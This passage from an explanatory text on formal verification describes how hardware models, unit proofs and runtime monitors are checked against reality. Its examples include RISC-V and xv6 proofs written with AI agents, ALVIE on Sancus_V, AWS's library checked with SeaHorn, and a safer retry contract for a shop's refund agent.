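If a model can run, engineers can give it and the real component the same inputs and compare the results. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a formal model of the RISC-V instruction set and a simulator generated from it. Running the official RISC-V test suite on the simulator exposed several errors in the model. In one, an instruction that should only read a register also tried to write to it. The register was read-only, so the model raised an exception where a real processor would have carried on. Theorems about the model would still have been valid, but they would have described a processor that behaves differently from real ones.

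Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, tested the model of a whole computer that they used to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. AI agents wrote the proofs. The model combines the official RISC-V processor specification with their own descriptions of shared memory, a disk and other devices. They wrote 77 tests and compared the model with the emulator QEMU, the JH7110 chip and the CVA6 processor design. The tests exposed 35 discrepancies. Many, such as an error in how the model prioritized interrupts, made no difference to xv6, but some affected assumptions that its proofs used.

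Someone has to investigate every discrepancy, and there can be many. *InSPECtor* (2026) compared processor descriptions written in the SLEIGH language with real hardware and recorded 589,713 differences in 38,920 groups. Many came from features that were specific to one processor or that the descriptions did not fully cover.

The reference that a model is tested against may also be wrong. RISC-V processors can keep some records of memory use automatically. Under the specification, this feature is off at startup, but the emulator QEMU starts with it on. The developers of xv6 had tested it only on QEMU, so they never noticed that its boot code failed to switch the feature on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug because their model followed the specification. Changing the model to match QEMU would have hidden the bug.

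*How can you trust formally verified software?*, a 2017 talk by the processor company Arm, recommends that a specification have several users, because each use is another chance to notice a mistake. The official RISC-V model already had many users when Kaashoek and Zeldovich, unable to complete a proof about memory, traced the problem to the model. It allowed one processor core to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted, which the model's developers agreed was an error.

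A finite set of tests cannot show that a hardware model is correct in every case. Proving that the model matches the hardware design would give stronger assurance, but *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020) points out that this requires access to the design. People who have only the finished chip have to check the model against measurements of the chip.

### Learning a model from the processor

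ALVIE works in the other direction, building a model from the implementation. *Bridging the Gap* applied it to Sancus_V, the small processor whose theorem says that interrupts give an attacker no new way to learn an enclave's secrets. The procedure has four steps:

1. A user lists the actions available to the attacker and the enclave, such as setting a timer or returning from an interrupt.
2. ALVIE turns sequences of actions into programs and runs them on a simulator generated from the processor's own hardware code. It records what the attacker could observe, including the time taken.
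3. It builds a state machine that predicts these observations, tests the predictions on random sequences, and corrects the machine whenever a prediction fails.
4. It repeats this for attackers with and without interrupts, and for a secret bit of 0 and of 1. If only the attacker with interrupts can tell the two secrets apart, the theorem does not hold for the implementation.

The number of random sequences in the r-th round of testing is

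(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + r ln 2), rounded up.

The experiments used ε = δ = 0.01, which gives 530 sequences in the first round and 1,154 in the tenth. With at least 99% probability, the final machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences, weighted by how often ALVIE would generate them. The comparison needs four machines, so confidence and accuracy both fall from 99% to about 96%.

Bognar and colleagues had manually found seven mismatches between Sancus_V's model and its implementation. ALVIE found six of them and missed the seventh because it could not yet create more than one enclave. One of the six concerned the delays that hide how long an instruction takes. The model assumed that no instruction takes more than six cycles, but one takes seven. ALVIE also found two new mismatches, both involving resets, and confirmed that earlier repairs had stopped the six known attacks. Simple experiments took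 about an hour on a large server, and complex ones took a couple of days.

The 96% is not the probability that the processor is safe, because ALVIE picks sequences at random and an attacker would search for one that works, even if ALVIE would rarely generate it. ALVIE also cannot find attacks that use actions missing from the user's list, so it does not address the attacker powers that Sancus_V's model left out.

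Making the implementation match the model would not necessarily make it safer either. In the model, an enclave that breaks a memory rule causes an exception that every attacker can see. Adding this exception to the processor would make the theorem hold again for these cases, but only because attackers without interrupts could then learn the secret too. *Bridging the Gap* suggests ignoring such violations where possible, which would stop the leak but depart from the model and require a new proof.

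### Checking a specification with a second tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks its C library aws-c-common with unit proofs. Each is a short program that calls one function with arbitrary inputs and states what should be true afterwards. The tool CBMC looks for any execution, up to a chosen size, that violates the statement. The choice of inputs is an environment assumption. CBMC's *Proof assumptions* gives the example of a proof that supplies network packets of at most 1,024 bytes, so it does not cover longer ones.

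In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined whether this verified library still had bugs. They ported all 169 unit proofs to SeaHorn, a tool similar to CBMC, and 153 of them to KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths one by one. They reported no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications.

One unit proof checked a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and reports an error if the result is too large. The specification mistakenly tested whether a + b was too large. CBMC was slow on this proof, so the engineers had limited a to two values, 0 and the largest 64-bit number. Neither value exposed the mistake, because the product always fits when a is 0, and when a is the largest number, the sum is too large whenever the product is. The mistake does show when a and b are both 2³², since the product, 2⁶⁴, doesn't fit but the sum,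 2³³, does. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the limit, and it found a counterexample.

AWS corrected the test, but the proof still did not cover the code that customers run. When CBMC checks the library, it replaces the multiplication function with its own operation, and the corrected specification uses the same operation. SeaHorn analyses the code that an ordinary compiler would compile. This also exposed a function that breaks one of C's rules about reading memory, which CBMC had not analysed because of another replacement. Priya and colleagues do not know whether this function misbehaves in practice, but it is a possible exception to their statement that the library had no new bugs.

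In another proof, an assertion came after a condition that could never be true, so no execution reached it. CBMC's coverage report had shown the line as unexecuted for at least two years, apparently without anyone noticing. A component specification was also wrong. The stand-in for a function that deletes a table entry did not reduce the entry count, which the researchers found by putting the real function back.

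The study took a year. For comparison, *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (2024) reports that three engineers wrote the library's original proofs in 24 weeks. SeaHorn now repeats all the checks every night in under eight minutes.

A second tool cannot reveal a requirement missing from the specification, because both tools use the same specification. Negative testing, which the PK toolkit uses, can reveal some omissions by deliberately breaking the code. seL4's developers also run ordinary tests on verified code to confirm that the kernel does what they intended, not just what its specification requires.

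### Letting the environment do more

An engineer can weaken an assumption from "the component does this" to "the component may do any of these things" and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the stronger assumption was unnecessary. If it fails, either the system has a bug or the proof needs a better argument. Smart-contract provers use this method when they treat a call to unknown code as able to change any data.

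Priya and colleagues first assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed. When they allowed any request to fail, one of the proofs no longer held because the library's definition of a valid buffer was wrong. The definition accepted an empty buffer with a recorded capacity above zero but no memory. The error had been there for at least two years. In response, AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous other problems.

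Kaashoek and Zeldovich weakened three assumptions about xv6's hardware:

| Original assumption | What the tests observed | Revised assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The disk handles requests in order | QEMU's disk changes the order | It may handle them in any order |
| Every core sees the latest data in memory | Cores on QEMU sometimes read older data | A core may read older data until it synchronises |
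| A core always fetches the latest instructions | The JH7110 runs old ones until told to refresh | A core may run old instructions until told to refresh |

The change to the disk required new proofs for the disk driver, but the file system's specification already allowed reordering. Before the change to instruction fetching, a proof could have succeeded with a bug from xv6 still in the kernel. When xv6 loaded a new program into memory that another had used, it did not tell the processor to refresh its instructions, so the new program could run pieces of the old one.

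One unrealistic assumption can make such a proof worthless. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that their theorem about surviving crashes assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. A crash could not damage files on such a computer, because each restart would discard everything written since the start. An AI agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work and it replied that this part was unfinished.

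Some assumptions cannot be removed. The xv6 proof still assumes that the disk writes each sector, its smallest unit, completely or not at all. If the disk could corrupt any sector at any time, no file system could guarantee much. Other assumptions are kept because changing them is too much work. The official RISC-V model describes one particular TLB, the cache of address translations. A test showed that QEMU sometimes keeps a translation that the modeled TLB would have discarded, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not change the model.

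### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Testing a system before deployment cannot rule out later changes in its environment. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for monitoring systems in which software controls something physical, such as cars and robots. The method derives conditions from a verified model and checks them during operation, with a proof that a run meeting them is safe. If a condition fails, the system switches to a safe action.

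Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller chooses the flow of water, f, and can choose again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and has room for m, the verified model allows a flow of at most

(m − x) / ε.

Suppose m = 100, x = 98 and ε = 4, so the limit is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller outputs 0.8, the tank could reach 101.2 litres before the next decision, so the monitor rejects that value. If the controller outputs 0.5, the tank should contain 99 litres after two seconds. A reading of 99.5 means that water is coming from somewhere the model doesn't include, so the theorem no longer applies and the monitor can start draining the tank.

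*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the monitor sits between the controller and the valves, so it can stop a bad decision before it has any effect. But it can detect the unexpected water only after some has entered, and if the water comes in faster than the drain can remove it, the tank will still overflow. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if reality stays within some limit of the model, and that limit is another environment assumption.

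Real sensors are inexact, so a monitor that required exact readings would raise constant false alarms. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors that allow for limited errors in sensors and controls. They also explain why a monitor cannot just check the safety property. If a car must stay at least a foot from the one in front, a monitor that triggers only when the gap reaches a foot is too late, so the monitor has to compare the gap with the stopping distance.

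In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues turned such monitors into verified executable programs and tried them on robots. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a faulty controller that this approach would not make safe, because the controller has already acted unsafely by the time the monitor detects a false assumption. In another of the paper's models, the monitor might brake unnecessarily.

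Smart contracts have an advantage over cars because Ethereum cancels the effects of a call that fails. Suppose the vault that pays too early checked, at the end of every withdrawal, that it held at least as many coins as it owed. M's second withdrawal would end with the vault holding 80 coins and owing 90, so the check would fail and Ethereum would return the 10 coins to the vault. Lending services make a similar check when they call a locked function on Curve before using its price. The monitor that Grossman and colleagues ran on Ethereum's history suggests that run-time checks can add little overhead and rarely block legitimate use.

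Someone still has to think of the right check. A check that rejected any trade that lowered the value of a pool's shares might have protected Balancer, but nobody had written that rule for the prover either. A badly chosen check can also create a new vulnerability, as Edgeware's test for an exact balance did.

### Proving the next layer down

Verifying a component turns an assumption about it into a theorem. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that seL4's compiled code correctly implements its C code. The proof covers the compiler's output, not the compiler itself, so engineers must repeat it whenever they recompile the kernel. According to seL4's list of assumptions, the proof removes the need to trust the compiler and linker, but only with the right compiler settings.

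Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed more assumptions by proving their theorem directly about the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel. The proof covers the boot code, the assembly code, the management of caches and address translation, and a disk that writes to memory by itself. seL4's proof assumes that all of these work correctly. One of the xv6 theorems also covers several user programs. It guarantees that if somebody types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages.

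The kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, which become 8,725 processor instructions. The whole development has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, and also paid to rent computers. In the process they found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program.

Recompiling a program moves its instructions, which invalidates proofs about particular addresses. Few people would have been willing to repair 1.6 million lines each time, but the agents did it for 26 new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. Adopting a corrected version of the processor model took 10.9 hours.

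The trusted computing base is still large. It includes the proof checker, the script that copies the compiled kernel into the checker, and the meaning of the theorem. For the theorem about typed commands, that meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 more for the processor model. A computer that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem, and the theorem does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

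Other researchers have verified the processor design too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe projects in which verified software runs on such a processor to switch a lightbulb or open a garage door. These systems have a single core and no interrupts, address translation or devices that write to memory. The proofs still depend on the physical chip behaving like its design, and Rowhammer shows that memory chips don't always do so.

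### Restricting where the system runs

Engineers can restrict a system to settings where its assumptions hold, even if those assumptions are false elsewhere. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, count such restrictions among the drawbacks of a proof. To keep the benefit of seL4's proofs, for example, users have to give up its multicore version and many optional features, and either verify the drivers of devices that write to memory or do without those devices. For TLS, limiting each pre-shared key to one client and one server prevents the Selfie attack, but if any of 100 devices may contact any other, they need 9,900 keys, two for each pair.

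Sometimes the program has to change. The original xv6 could print debugging messages even when a student's mistake had frozen the rest of the kernel, because the printing code did not wait for locks. In the verified version, the printing code waits for locks, and there is no longer a keyboard command for listing the running programs. These losses are small for most users but matter to the students xv6 was written for.

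A restriction also works only while someone enforces it. Uniswap's first version was safe with tokens that never called back, but anyone could open a pool for a token that did call back.

### Repairing the refund example

The shop could restrict its agent to one refund request per order and send every timeout to an employee. That would prevent double payment at the price of staff time. To let the agent retry safely, the shop needs a different contract with the payment service:

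| Part of the contract | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Order and amount | Order, amount and an identifier that belongs to the order |
| Effect | Each "ok" means one payment | The service pays at most once for each identifier, however many requests arrive |
| "Ok" | The tool has paid | The payment is complete, not queued |
| Error | No money has moved | Only "refused" means that no money has moved or will move; anything else means "unknown" |

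The monitor requires every refund request to carry the order's identifier and the approved amount. The payments that result from the agent's calls for one order then fall into two groups:

payments = those under the order's identifier + those that the calls set off under any other identifier

The effect clause limits the first group to one payment. The second group is empty if the frame condition holds, so the total is at most one payment. The argument no longer depends on what an error means.

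If the reply to a $40 refund request is lost, the agent records the outcome as "unknown" and resends the request with the same identifier. The service recognises the identifier and replies that it has already paid, so the total stays at $40. If the first request was only delayed, the service pays on the second and ignores the first when it arrives. The agent can therefore retry until it gets a definite answer, so a lost message need not leave the customer unpaid.

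The repaired contract also depends on assumptions. The service must remember each identifier for as long as an old request might still arrive. The second agent, which handles complaints, must use the same identifier, or the customer will again receive $80. The identifier must also match what the shop counts as one refund. If a customer returns two items from an order on different days, an identifier for the whole order would block the second refund. These assumptions are easier to check than the original error clause because they concern the design of two systems rather than what happens to each message on the network.

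The agent should also check the payment service's ledger before it closes the case or tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the ledger shows the payment, the payment went through; otherwise the outcome is still "unknown", because the request may still be in transit or the ledger may be out of date.

Before relying on the contract, the shop can test it on a trial account by dropping replies, delaying requests and delivering them twice, then comparing the ledger with the payments it should show. If 299 independent trials produce no double payment, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such faults would cause one. As with ALVIE, the figure applies only to the kinds of fault the shop tried.

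Researchers have tried some of these repairs on agents, though mostly in simulated services:

| Repair | Tried on agents? | Result or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Yes | It prevented most duplicates in Li's experiments |
| Reading back past actions | Yes | Without identifiers it can mislead, as Li found when agents trusted lookups that were out of date |
| Injected timeouts and repeats | Yes | Li's experiments used both |
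| "Unknown" as an outcome | Proposed, but apparently not measured separately | Trofimov and Novikov's analysis of what a timeout reveals |
| Repeating the tests when the tool changes | Apparently not | Inference from xv6, Sancus_V and aws-c-common, where researchers repeat their checks on new versions |

The last repair is harder for an agent's tool than for xv6, because xv6's developers know when they have changed the kernel. The owner of a payment service may change how the service behaves without changing its version number or description. The shop should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule as well as after every announced change.
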